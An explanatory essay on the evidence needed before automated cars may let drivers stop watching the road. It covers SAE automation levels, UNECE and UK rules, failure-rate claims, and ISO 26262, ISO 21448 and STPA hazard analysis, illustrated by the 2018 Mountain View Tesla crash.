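# "Designed to" and "able to always" in automated driving: the evidence needed before a driver may stop watching the road

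## What changes when the driver stops watching the road

Driving automation steers a car and controls its speed for minutes or hours at a time. In most cars that have it, the driver must keep watching the road and correct the system when it goes wrong. A few systems let the driver read or answer messages while the car drives, but the driver must take over when the car signals. The maker of either kind can truthfully say that it designed the system to drive on a motorway. That describes the system's purpose but doesn't give its failure rate, which matters far more once nobody is watching the road.

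In March 2018 a Tesla Model X in California appears to have made the same steering error twice in one week. On Monday, while steering itself along Highway 101 in Mountain View, it pulled left, apparently towards the paved triangle between the through lane and a left-hand exit. The driver had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. He texted a friend that the car had nearly taken him into the median again. On Friday the car pulled left into the triangle. A game was open on the driver's phone, and he neither steered nor braked. The car hit an already wrecked crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at 114 km/h, and he died.

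The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used data stored in the car to reconstruct the last ten seconds before the crash in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). The steering turned left 5.9 seconds before impact, about 170 metres from the barrier. Two seconds later the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to speed up from 100 km/h towards the 121 km/h the driver had set. It gave no warning that it had left its lane or that a barrier lay ahead.

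The comparison between the two days has gaps. The car's data did not include its position, so investigators inferred the location of the Monday swerve (and of a similar one on 27 February) from the driver's routine and route. They could not tell from the phone's logs whether he was holding it on the Friday. The logs also show the game active on the Monday morning, so he was probably not supervising the car closely then either. But the software was the same on both days, because all 13 of Tesla's attempts to update the car between 14 and 23 March failed. As far as the records show, the difference was whether the driver was paying attention at the moment of the swerve, and a book would have had the same effect as the game.

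A dangerous error is a system action or omission that would lead to a crash if nobody corrected it. The Friday swerve was one, and the Monday swerve very probably was too. An intervention is a supervising driver's correction of the system, such as the one the driver made on Monday.

### Hands off the wheel, eyes off the road

Tesla required the driver of that car to hold the wheel at intervals. Some newer hands-off systems drop this requirement, but the driver must still watch the road. They are easily confused with eyes-off systems, which allow the driver to stop watching while the system is active, provided the driver responds to takeover requests. Hands-off driving leaves the driver somewhat less ready to steer but still relies on the driver to notice when something is wrong.

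A crash in San Antonio, Texas, shows how much hands-free driving still depends on the driver. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. Another driver had seen the Honda and changed lanes around it, the NTSB reported. The Ford did not brake automatically before the collision, according to WardsAuto. Its driver did not respond either, which the NTSB attributed to distraction, probably by the navigation system, and to overreliance on the automation, in a finding quoted by Collision Repair Mag. Ford had released him only from holding the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes the driver of such a car as responsible for monitoring the surroundings and detecting hazards.

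### Who does what at each level

Engineers and regulators sort these systems into levels set out by SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) defines the driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and recognising what is there, responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing the destination or the route. The levels depend on how a system and a person divide this task.

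At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to supervise it and handle the rest. This is a driver assistance system, the type fitted to both the Tesla and the Ford. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task while it is active, but the person in the driver's seat has to be ready to take over on request. This is eyes-off driving. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, so nobody has to be ready to take over. Systems from Level 3 upwards are called automated driving systems. (Level 0 is ordinary driving, Level 1 automates either steering or speed but not both, and Level 5 is Level 4 without limits on where and when the system can drive.) Makers have sold very few eyes-off systems, and almost everything on the market in early 2026 was Level 2, according to a Reuters report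 in TimesLIVE.

A level of automation means little without the system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic conditions the maker designed it for. SAE International gives the example of a system for low-speed motorway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. A high-level system for narrow conditions can be easier to build than a lower-level one for wide conditions. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

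| | Level 2 (hands-on or hands-off) | Level 3 (eyes-off) | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who watches the road | Driver | System | System |
| Who catches an error that the system does not notice | Driver | Nobody, except by luck | Nobody, except by luck |
| Who acts on a problem that the system does notice | Driver, at once | Driver, after a takeover request | System |
| What happens if the driver does not respond | The car may stop in its lane | The car may stop in its lane | The system brings the car to a safe stop |

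The second row shows the change between Level 2 and Level 3 that matters for safety. At Level 2, the driver is a safeguard against every kind of error, as long as they are paying attention. At Level 3, the driver is still a safeguard against problems the system alerts them to, and against a few that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a broken steering joint that pulls the car to one side. No human safeguard remains against a silent error like the one at Mountain View.

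The table describes roles, which follow from the system's design. In SAE International's scheme, a person who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the one who should respond, and a system that performs badly keeps the level its maker gave it. The 2021 edition of the *Taxonomy* keeps this principle. The 2018 text does not attach a failure rate to any level.

### The takeover request and the safe stop

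A takeover request is the system's signal that the driver must resume driving. The system issues it when it detects a fault in itself or finds that it is about to leave its operating conditions. SAE International distinguishes being ready for this signal from watching for it. A person can hear a fire alarm, for example, without having monitored the alarm. The driver of an eyes-off car may therefore attend to something else, but may not sleep. UNECE, the United Nations commission that writes vehicle rules for many countries, requires lane-keeping systems of this kind to switch off any on-board display the driver was using for other things as soon as the request is issued.

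The system has to keep driving while the driver looks up, works out what is happening and takes the wheel. SAE International describes this as at least several seconds, and long enough for a typical person to respond appropriately. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies the regulation of automated driving, put the minimum at six seconds and "probably much more" in the TimesLIVE report. At 105 km/h, a car travels 175 metres in six seconds. At Mountain View, 5.9 seconds passed between the first movement of the steering and the impact. By Smith's measure, a request to take over at the moment of the error would have come too late. An eyes-off system therefore has to foresee most of its difficulties, since recognising them as they happen may not be enough.

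If nobody answers, the car should come to a stop where it is least likely to cause a crash. SAE International calls this a minimal risk condition. A Level 4 system must be able to reach one without help, by leaving the traffic lanes if it can or stopping in its path if it cannot. A Level 3 system may be able to do so in some places, such as beside an empty hard shoulder, but not in others. There, the maker may have designed the car, as a last resort, to brake to a halt in its own lane and turn on its hazard lights. Some Level 2 cars do the same, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires it of the driver assistance systems it covers. Stopping in the lane is better than driving on with nobody in charge, but it leaves a stationary car in moving traffic, like the Honda in San Antonio.

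### Reliability as a failure rate

Reliability can be measured as a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per hour or per kilometre in stated conditions. The rate has to specify the kind of failure, because "failures" could include anything from a late indicator to a head-on collision, and the conditions, because it could have been measured on an empty road on a dry afternoon.

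Makers and journalists often prefer to give the percentage of successful trips, which sounds more impressive than it is. Suppose a system completes 99.99% of its 20 km trips without a dangerous error. It then makes one dangerous error per 10,000 trips, which is one per 200,000 km, or one per 2,000 hours at 100 km/h. A driver who used it for 10,000 km a year would meet an error about once in 20 years and could reasonably think it flawless. A fleet of 100,000 such cars, each driven that far, would cover a billion kilometres a year and produce 5,000 errors, about 14 a day.

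The distance per error implied by the percentage also depends on trip length. With trips of 2 km, the same 99.99% means one error per 20,000 km; with trips of 100 km, it means one per million km. The percentage also averages over conditions. If 5% of the distance is driven in rain and all the errors happen there, the system that makes one error per 200,000 km overall makes one per 10,000 km in rain. A driver deciding whether to look away in the rain needs the figure for rain, not the overall one.

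How many of these errors end in a crash depends on who is there to catch them. For a supervised system the relation is simple:

crash rate = rate of dangerous errors × share of errors that nobody corrects

If drivers supervising the system above miss one error in a hundred, a figure chosen for illustration, it crashes once per 20 million km. If the same drivers read instead, and the unchanged system does not warn them of its errors, every error goes uncorrected and it crashes once per 200,000 km. To match the old crash rate with nobody watching, the maker has to make dangerous errors a hundred times rarer. A good crash record under supervision is therefore weak evidence for eyes-off use, because it depends partly on drivers correcting the system's errors.

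The share of errors that drivers miss also varies. UNECE warns in its regulation that drivers will trust a better assistance system more and supervise it less closely. If errors become ten times rarer but drivers miss ten times the share of them, the crash rate stays the same.

In an eyes-off car, crashes come from two sources. Errors that the system doesn't announce lead directly to crashes. Problems that it announces lead to a crash only if the driver fails to take over in time and the car's own attempt to stop also fails. A manufacturer can therefore reduce crashes by building a system that makes fewer errors, or one that detects more problems early enough to ask the driver to take over.

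### Three ways to fail

Parts of an automated driving system can break. In an example from SAE International, the radar in a Level 3 car fails, and the car can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The system detects the fault, asks the driver to take over and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds. A broken part often leaves signs that the system can check for, and a second sensor or computer can take its place.

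A system can also work as built and misjudge the scene. The NTSB attributed the swerve in the fatal Mountain View crash to limits in the software that interpreted the camera images. Investigators did not trace it to any broken part, and a check of the components would have found nothing wrong. Tesla's engineers thought the system had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, or had found a stronger line on the left, or both. The lines at the edge of the triangle were worn and the sun was low ahead, though the investigators could see the markings easily. The crash warning gave no alert, but it was not defective, since Tesla had designed it to detect vehicles and not crash cushions. At Level 2, SAE International's definition of a system failure excludes temporary lapses like this when they come from limits in the design.

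The last possibility is that the driver uses the system outside its operating conditions. In March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla with Autopilot active drove under a semitrailer that was crossing the highway from a private driveway, and the car's driver died. Tesla instructed drivers to use the steering function only on highways with a central divider, clear markings and no cross-traffic. The NTSB named Tesla's failure to make the car enforce these limits as a contributing cause.

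An eyes-off system takes over much of this responsibility from the driver. In SAE International's scheme, it permits activation only within its operating conditions and requests a takeover before it leaves them, so it has to recognise fog, roadworks or a missing line. If it fails to, use outside those conditions becomes the system's error. The Mountain View crash came close to such use, because Tesla's instructions also advised against using the steering function where lane markings were faded. An attentive driver could have seen the worn paint and taken the wheel, but an eyes-off system would have had to detect it early enough for a driver who was reading to take over.

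## What the words in standards and rules commit a maker to

A maker who says a car is "designed to drive itself on a motorway" is stating the system's purpose, and that statement stays true even after the system fails. If the maker says the car is "able to always drive itself on a motorway", a single failure makes the claim false. No finite test can prove that claim, because the car could still fail after the test ends.

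In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on supervised driving automation, Phil Koopman imagines a car that stops at 999 stop signs in a row and then tries to drive through the thousandth. The maker can still truthfully say that it designed the car to stop at stop signs, but not that the car always does. An inspector who saw only the record of the first 999 signs would have found no evidence against either claim.

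An engineer can check a "designed to" claim against the specification and the software, and sometimes the claim is false. For example, Tesla could not truthfully have claimed that it designed its crash warning to detect the crash cushion at Mountain View. A design claim therefore helps an investigator tell an error from something the maker never attempted.

Rules for automated driving often use the word "capable", which falls between "designed to" and "able to always". In ordinary speech, people can be able to do something even if they sometimes fail at it. Someone who stalls the engine once a month is able to drive, and someone who stalls at every junction perhaps isn't. The word doesn't specify how many failures are too many, so if a rule requires a "capable" system, somebody still has to decide.

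### Three wordings for driver assistance

In the introduction to Regulation 171, on driver assistance systems, UNECE explains three wordings used in its requirements. UNECE expects a system to always meet a requirement that begins "the system shall", including in all relevant tests. "The system shall aim to" marks a requirement that the system should generally meet, though this "might not always be appropriate or achievable" in the circumstances, or outside disturbances may make the result vary. "The system shall be designed to" marks a requirement that is difficult to verify by measuring performance and that an authority can check more readily by examining the design, for example the software's strategies for controlling the car.

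UNECE uses "shall be designed to" to indicate how an authority will check a requirement, although the phrase can sound like a promise only to have tried. It uses "shall aim to" where it accepts that the system may fall short. The weakness of "designed to" is that a design provides limited evidence. An authority can learn from it what the software should do when it reads a no-overtaking sign, but would need other evidence to learn how often the camera misreads the sign in low sun.

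When the system starts a manoeuvre itself, it "shall be designed to" follow national traffic rules. UNECE concedes that full compliance might not be achievable, because the rules are complex and differ between countries, but it considers that the driver's continued involvement compensates for this. So this "designed to" requirement allows for failure, on the basis that a driver is watching.

The requirements about the driver also show why the wording varies. The system shall aim to prevent reasonably foreseeable misuse, a result no maker can guarantee because it depends partly on the driver. The system shall also be designed to keep drivers from activities that ordinary driving would not permit. A test can check whether a camera detects that the driver is looking down, but UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking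 about it.

Even a plain "shall" commits the maker to more than tests can establish. A system that fails a relevant test has not met the requirement, but passing every test shows only that it met the requirement in those tests. For situations the tests did not cover, UNECE relies on an audit of the maker's documents and on the maker's monitoring of cars in use.

### Capable by definition

In the same introduction, UNECE explains why the driver of an assisted car may not disengage from driving. Only an automated driving system may permit that, because only such a system "by definition, is capable of managing all driving situations reasonably expected" in its operating conditions without further input from the driver. The capability is part of the definition, and UNECE refers to SAE International's levels for the classification. The wording still sounds like a statement about performance, and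 except for "reasonably expected" it comes close to "always".

SAE International says its levels "are assigned, rather than measured, and reflect the design intent" of the manufacturer. The assignment normally draws on what the manufacturer knows from design, development and testing, but SAE International says that in practice nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively verify a system's level. A system designed for Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 because it encounters a road it cannot drive on.

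The two texts together can lead to a circular argument. Suppose a maker assigns Level 3 to a new motorway system. Under SAE International's scheme, this makes it an automated driving system, and by UNECE's sentence, an automated driving system is capable of managing every situation that one can reasonably expect. Before anyone has driven the car, the maker seems to have shown that the driver may look away.

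UNECE's sentence makes better sense as a condition. A system should not get permission to let the driver stop watching the road until somebody has shown that it can manage these situations. Regulation 171 does not address this requirement because it covers only systems that the driver supervises.

Design intent alone also does not justify calling a system Level 4. SAE International gives the example of a system that occasionally relies on a remote person to take over when it cannot continue. This system can properly be called Level 3, whatever its maker calls it, because the recurring need for a person is part of how it works. An isolated malfunction does not change a system's level, because it concerns only how well the system works.

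### The safety requirement for eyes-off lane keeping

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the amended text allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation's central safety requirement contains several obligations, and a single failure affects them differently.

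The activated system shall "manage all situations including failures", which is the phrase in the requirement closest to "always". The system may manage a situation by driving through it, by asking the driver to take over, or by stopping the car if the driver does not respond.

The system must also be free of "unreasonable risks" for the people in the car and other road users. In an annex on the safety assessment, UNECE defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". A system that causes some crashes could therefore meet this requirement, provided that careful drivers would have done at least as much harm over the same distance. The definition contains no number, so somebody has to work out how much harm careful drivers do.

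Then UNECE forbids the system to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Here one failure is enough. If an eyes-off car repeated the Mountain View swerve, its maker could point to ten million uneventful kilometres and would still, very probably, be in breach. UNECE itself lists missing lane markings among the unplanned events that call for a takeover request, along with roadworks, bad weather and a load falling from a lorry. A careful driver would also have had no trouble avoiding a stationary barrier. (For three types of motorway event, UNECE uses two models of a driver to separate preventable cases from the rest, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a paper in the European Commission's research repository.)

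A maker has to satisfy both obligations. A system could have fewer crashes overall than careful drivers and still cause a crash that any of them would have avoided. It could also avoid every preventable collision in the tests and still have a higher overall risk on the road than those drivers.

The wording on traffic rules also changes when nobody supervises. An assistance system shall be *designed to* follow the rules when it starts a manoeuvre, whereas an eyes-off lane-keeping system *shall comply* with those of the country where it is driving. UNECE wrote the eyes-off regulation first, so the later explanation of these verbs may not apply to it. Still, one would expect this difference, because the eyes-off system can't rely on a driver to compensate for its shortcomings.

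The requirement is about how the system performs, but where prescribed tests have not measured performance, the authority assesses how the system was designed. The maker demonstrates compliance partly through those tests, which take place on tracks and public roads. For conditions they do not cover, the maker relies mainly on an inspection of its approach to safety. In that inspection, UNECE requires the authority to assess whether the system "is designed and was developed to operate" without unreasonable risk in the declared operating conditions.

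An authority cannot test every situation, but it does not have to take the maker's word either. The maker must supply a statement that the system is free from unreasonable risks. The authority then uses spot checks and tests to verify that the supporting argument is strong enough and that the maker did what its documents describe. If satisfied, the authority deems the remaining risk acceptable for the vehicle to enter service, but this judgment does not prove that the system always works. The maker remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

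Newer rules depend even more on the maker's argument. On 24 June 2026 UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The maker has to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal for companion technical rules that would require the safety case to demonstrate that the system is capable of safely performing the whole driving task.

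UNECE says an automated driving system must match or exceed a competent human driver, as reported in Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs. With fewer fixed tests, more depends on how precisely the maker states what its system can do.

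### The British self-driving test

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires both design intent and capability. To satisfy the self-driving test, a vehicle must be "designed or adapted with the intention" that one of its features will allow it to travel autonomously, and it must be "capable of doing so, by means of that feature, safely and legally". A vehicle therefore fails if its maker intended it to drive itself but it cannot do so safely and legally, or if it can but its maker designed it for use under supervision.

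Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Hands-off driving under supervision therefore does not count, and the relevant capability is what the car can do without a driver ready to correct it.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so neither word requires perfection. The Secretary of State judges both for particular locations and circumstances. A car might therefore pass for motorways and fail for town streets, and the authorisation has to specify where it applies. In judging, the Secretary of State must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles, which must be framed with a view to a level of safety at least equal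 to that of careful and competent human drivers. The *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the Act call this level of safety an "ambition", which is a softer word than "requirement".

The minister must also set handover requirements for any car that can hand control back to someone in the driving seat. The car must keep travelling safely and legally while the person prepares to take over, and respond safely if the person never does. This duty applies only so far as the minister considers it "reasonably practicable".

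A car can satisfy the test even with a small risk of breaking traffic law, so one infraction does not show that it fell short. But one infraction by an authorised vehicle is a ground on which the minister may vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the consent of the company responsible for the vehicle. The minister can therefore reconsider whether the car is capable after a single infraction, without first having to find that it isn't.

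None of this was in operation yet in 2025. *Automated vehicles* (2025), a consultation by CCAV, the government's unit for connected and automated vehicles, gave the second half of 2027 as the target for the full framework. In the meantime, an Act of 2018 lets ministers list vehicles that are capable of safely driving themselves.

### Choosing Level 2

If a level records the maker's intention, a maker can choose the level that suits it. Koopman calls this the Level 2 loophole. Many US states have laws on automated vehicles that apply to Levels 3, 4 and 5. A company can avoid these laws by putting a person in the driver's seat, declaring that person responsible for safety and calling the system Level 2, even if the car's driving is no different from a robotaxi's. Koopman writes that the difference between Level 2 and Level 4 is "essentially in the mind of ..." and that an observer cannot see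 it in the technology.

Koopman extends the argument to a car that has no driving controls and a supervisor in an office, perhaps watching ten cars at once. Its maker might still argue that the car is Level 2 because a human supervises it. He wants legislators to regulate advanced Level 2 systems that are easy to confuse with robotaxis, and to treat any vehicle that someone can steer remotely, directly or indirectly, as an automated vehicle, whatever its maker calls it.

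Defenders of the levels usually argue that they only divide up the work of driving and were never a safety rating, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. SAE International says that its taxonomy imposes no requirements and implies no judgment of performance. On this view, legislators are at fault for using a vocabulary to decide who needs a permit.

That seems right as a defence of the taxonomy, but it does not close the loophole. SAE International does rule out one version, in which a company developing a Level 4 system calls it Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it on the road. But to enforce this, an authority would have to establish what the company intends, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests will settle the matter. The authority would probably have to look at business plans, internal documents and advertising.

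How much a maker gains by declaring Level 2 depends on where it sells the car. In countries that apply Regulation 171, the system still needs approval, under rules that assume an attentive driver. In Britain, the first half of the self-driving test also depends on intention, so a maker can stay outside the authorisation scheme by designing for supervised use. But the Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle with terms that ministers reserve for self-driving ones, or in a way that is likely to confuse drivers about whether it can travel autonomously. Such confusion is common. In a 2022 survey of 2,000 British car owners cited by CCAV, 52% wrongly believed that they could already buy a car that drives itself.

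The Level 2 label may also protect makers less in court than they hope. Many argue that the driver is fully responsible for a crash because the driver had to supervise. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, the law professor Cassandra Burke Robertson (2024) argues that this is probably wrong under current US product liability law. If a maker encouraged drivers to trust the system, and a driver could not react in time when that trust proved misplaced, the maker is likely to bear the primary liability, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's own fault. She opens with Tesla's 2016 statement that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", which is hard to reconcile with a defence that the driver was in charge.

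### Turning "always" into a claim that someone can test

A maker that does want to release the driver needs a claim that is stronger than "designed to" and that, unlike "always", evidence can support. It might read as follows, with figures chosen for illustration:

*On motorways with a central barrier, in dry daylight at up to 95 km/h, software version 4.2 makes fewer than one dangerous error per 10 million km, at 95% confidence.*

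| Part of the claim | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | A dangerous error | The maker can count only crashes and ignore errors that a test driver corrected |
| Conditions | Motorway with a central barrier, dry, daylight, up to 95 km/h | Easy kilometres hide errors in difficult ones |
| Rate | Fewer than one per 10 million km | One error refutes the claim, or no number of errors can |
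| Confidence | 95% | A short, lucky run looks like proof |
| Software version | 4.2 | Old results pass for evidence about new software |

A single claim about the rate of dangerous errors is unlikely to be enough, because a system can fail in several ways. Under the British test, breaking a traffic rule matters even when nobody is in danger, so it would need its own rate. Late takeover requests would also need one, because the count of dangerous errors might miss them if the test driver was watching the road and took over easily.

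UNECE distinguishes the maximum speed that a maker declares for its system in optimum conditions from the maximum at which the system will operate given the current weather and the condition of its sensors. A speed of 130 km/h in an advertisement is probably the first. If the system permits only 80 km/h in rain, good results at 130 km/h in sunshine are a poor guide to its error rate in rain.

The rules above mostly refer to a careful and competent driver, which gives a maker a standard but no rate. To get a rate, someone has to estimate how often such drivers crash on the same kind of road in the same conditions. An average over all drivers and roads would be too lenient a benchmark for a dry motorway, since it includes drunk drivers and busy junctions. The maker must also say how often a dangerous error leads to a crash, because the benchmark counts crashes and the claim counts errors. With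 nobody watching, it is safest to assume that every unannounced error ends in a crash.

Confidence reflects how much data supports the figure. The maker states a confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at a chosen confidence level, usually 95%. This bound must be below the claimed failure rate.

A car looks the same after a software update, so the software version is easy to overlook. Both UNECE regulations provide for an identification number for the software relevant to the approval. For eyes-off lane keeping, that number must change when a new version alters what a unit does under the regulation. If one of Tesla's updates had succeeded between the two swerves at Mountain View, nobody could have assumed that the software still worked the same way when the car swerved on Friday.

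## Analysing the design before the car is driven

A maker can begin to support a "designed to" claim before the car is driven. Its engineers list what could go wrong and show how the design deals with each item. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to this work. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faulty parts or software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as built, as seems to have happened at Mountain View.

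The same hazard can fall under either standard, depending on its cause. Suppose a lorry has broken down in a motorway lane and an eyes-off car approaches at 108 km/h while its driver reads. The car's camera system does not recognise the lorry. An eyes-off lane-keeping system has to cope with this. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) describes UN rules under which such a system can detect the risk of hitting a stationary vehicle and stop. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to stop. If the camera system recognises the lorry only from 40 metres away, the car hits it at 74 km/h.

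### A fault in the camera

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), starts with a concept phase in which engineers define the system, analyse its hazards and rate the risks, and then draw up a safety concept. Here the system consists of the forward camera, the computer that interprets its images and the connection to the brakes.

To find hazards, engineers ask how each function of the system could malfunction. Many use a fixed list of guidewords, such as "loss of function", so that they do not depend on whatever comes to mind. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes an analysis of a lane-centring system that applied seven guidewords to each of 24 functions, giving 168 questions. For the camera, the possible malfunctions would include a lost, late or frozen picture. A frozen picture is particularly dangerous because the system could mistake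 an old image of an empty road for the current view.

The engineers then rate each hazard for severity, for exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters) and for controllability (whether the driver or someone else can still avoid the harm). These ratings determine a safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Hitting the lorry could kill, so its severity gets the top rating. Suppose drivers come up behind a stationary vehicle or queue on a motorway about once a month. If an attentive driver would normally brake in time, the hazard is rated B. If the driver is reading, it is rated C, although no component has changed. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, gave every hazardous event in a fully automated car the worst controllability rating.

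Engineers use the hazards to set safety goals for the whole vehicle, then derive requirements for its parts from those goals. For example, the computer might have to check that each image has a new time stamp and detect a frozen picture within a tenth of a second. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied this process to a generic system for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and derived five safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

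The design also has to specify what happens after the computer detects the fault. In a supervised car, sounding a warning and switching the system off can be enough, because the driver is watching. Engineers call this a fail-safe design. An eyes-off car has to keep steering and braking while the driver puts the book down, so it needs a fail-operational design, in which enough parts still work to keep driving for a while. Becker and colleagues describe both designs and give an example of how to match them to levels of automation.

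ISO 26262 sets target rates for random hardware failures. At level D, hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. Makers can estimate such rates because they have data on how often chips and connectors fail. Software does not wear out, and the standard prescribes development methods for it rather than a target failure rate.

None of this helps if the camera delivers a perfect picture but the software mistakes the lorry for sky. The concept-phase part of ISO 26262 explicitly does not address a system's nominal performance. According to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals only with departures from it.

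### A working camera that misses the lorry

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which a car can lack in two ways. The specification may have a gap. For example, it may cover vehicles that the camera views from behind but not a lorry that has jackknifed across the lane. Or the technology may fall short of the specification, for example because the software can't distinguish a pale trailer from a bright sky. Low sun would then be a triggering condition, ISO's term for a circumstance that turns a latent weakness into hazardous behaviour.

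In a note to the standard's definition of the operational design domain, ISO explains that "designed" means "specified". A system therefore counts as designed for rain if its specification includes rain, even if nobody has shown that it recognises lorries in the rain.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the process in ISO 21448. It begins with the system's specification, for example motorways in daylight at up to 130 km/h. The engineers then look for hazardous behaviour that could arise from the system as specified, such as not braking for a stationary vehicle. They can set a behaviour aside if, for every hazard it leads to, people can generally control the situation or no harm results. The maker of a hands-off system might argue that an attentive driver can generally avoid a stationary lorry, but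 that argument doesn't apply when the driver is reading. For the hazards that remain, the maker has to set a criterion for acceptable risk, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre.

The engineers then look for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that could trigger them. These conditions include low sun, a pale trailer, a dirty windscreen, a lorry just over the crest of a hill, and a van ahead that swerves away at the last moment and reveals the lorry. If the risk looks too high, the engineers change the design and repeat the analysis. Otherwise they plan tests, run them on the known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, the maker has to monitor the cars in use.

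The maker could change the design by adding a radar, excluding low sun from the operating conditions, or lowering the system's speed limit. If the camera system reliably recognises stationary lorries from 60 metres and the brakes act after half a second, the car can stop in time from 86 km/h. From 130 km/h it would need about 127 metres. The system could also ask the driver to take over. That works for glare, which the system can measure from the picture and perhaps predict from the time and the direction of the road, but not for a lorry it has not detected.

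An ISO example shows how much protection driver supervision adds in theory. A Level 2 motorway system steers wrongly in certain conditions, and a camera inside the car checks that the driver is paying attention. Someone is harmed only if those conditions occur while the driver is inattentive and something prevents the camera from detecting the inattention in time. In an eyes-off car, the steering error alone is enough to cause harm.

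### Wrong commands from working parts

Analysing a system part by part can miss accidents that happen when every part does its job. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for this reason. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) writes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

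STPA treats the car, its software and its driver as controllers that send commands and receive feedback. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, a case study of an automated bus, describes four steps. Analysts define the purpose of the analysis, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions and work out how each could come about. An unsafe control action is a command, or the lack of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types, which the examples below apply to the lorry.

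| Type | Braking | Takeover request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed but not given | The system does not brake for the lorry | The system gives no request although glare is blinding the camera |
| Given but not needed | The system brakes hard for a road sign | The system makes so many needless requests that the driver starts to ignore them |
| Given at the wrong time | The system brakes from 40 metres away | The request comes two seconds before the lorry |
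| Lasts too long or ends too soon | The system releases the brakes before the car has stopped | The request ends when the driver touches the wheel without looking up |

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) used STPA to choose which faults to inject into openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. In one simulation, faulty radar data made the software stop braking too soon.

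Elizebeth, Khastgir and Jennings applied STPA to an automated lane-keeping system in 2025 and found 87 potential unsafe control actions, according to *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026). The causes included software faults, sensor limits and errors between driver and machine, such as a driver relying on the system too much. One analysis of an eyes-off system therefore covered both faults and dangers that can arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera missing a lorry.

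Abdulkhaleq and colleagues found 27 unsafe control actions in their fully automated car. In the one they trace in full, the driving computer fails to send a valid path to the unit that controls the car's motion. One possible cause is that communication with a remote server drops out while the car is going too fast on a highway, so the computer receives wrong signals. The matching safety constraint is that the computer "must always provide a valid trajectory" on a highway. "Always" is a requirement here, and the engineers still have to make the car meet it.

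The driver's commands can be unsafe too. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists a driver who does not ask for control back after the car has left its operating conditions, and a system that does not respond when the driver asks. An analysis of the camera alone would probably miss both failures.

The totals of 87 and 27 do not measure how dangerous the systems are. Each unsafe control action adds one to the total, whether it happens once a week or never. The two studies also covered different systems. Analysts who split commands more finely get a longer list, and a long list may just reflect a thorough analysis.

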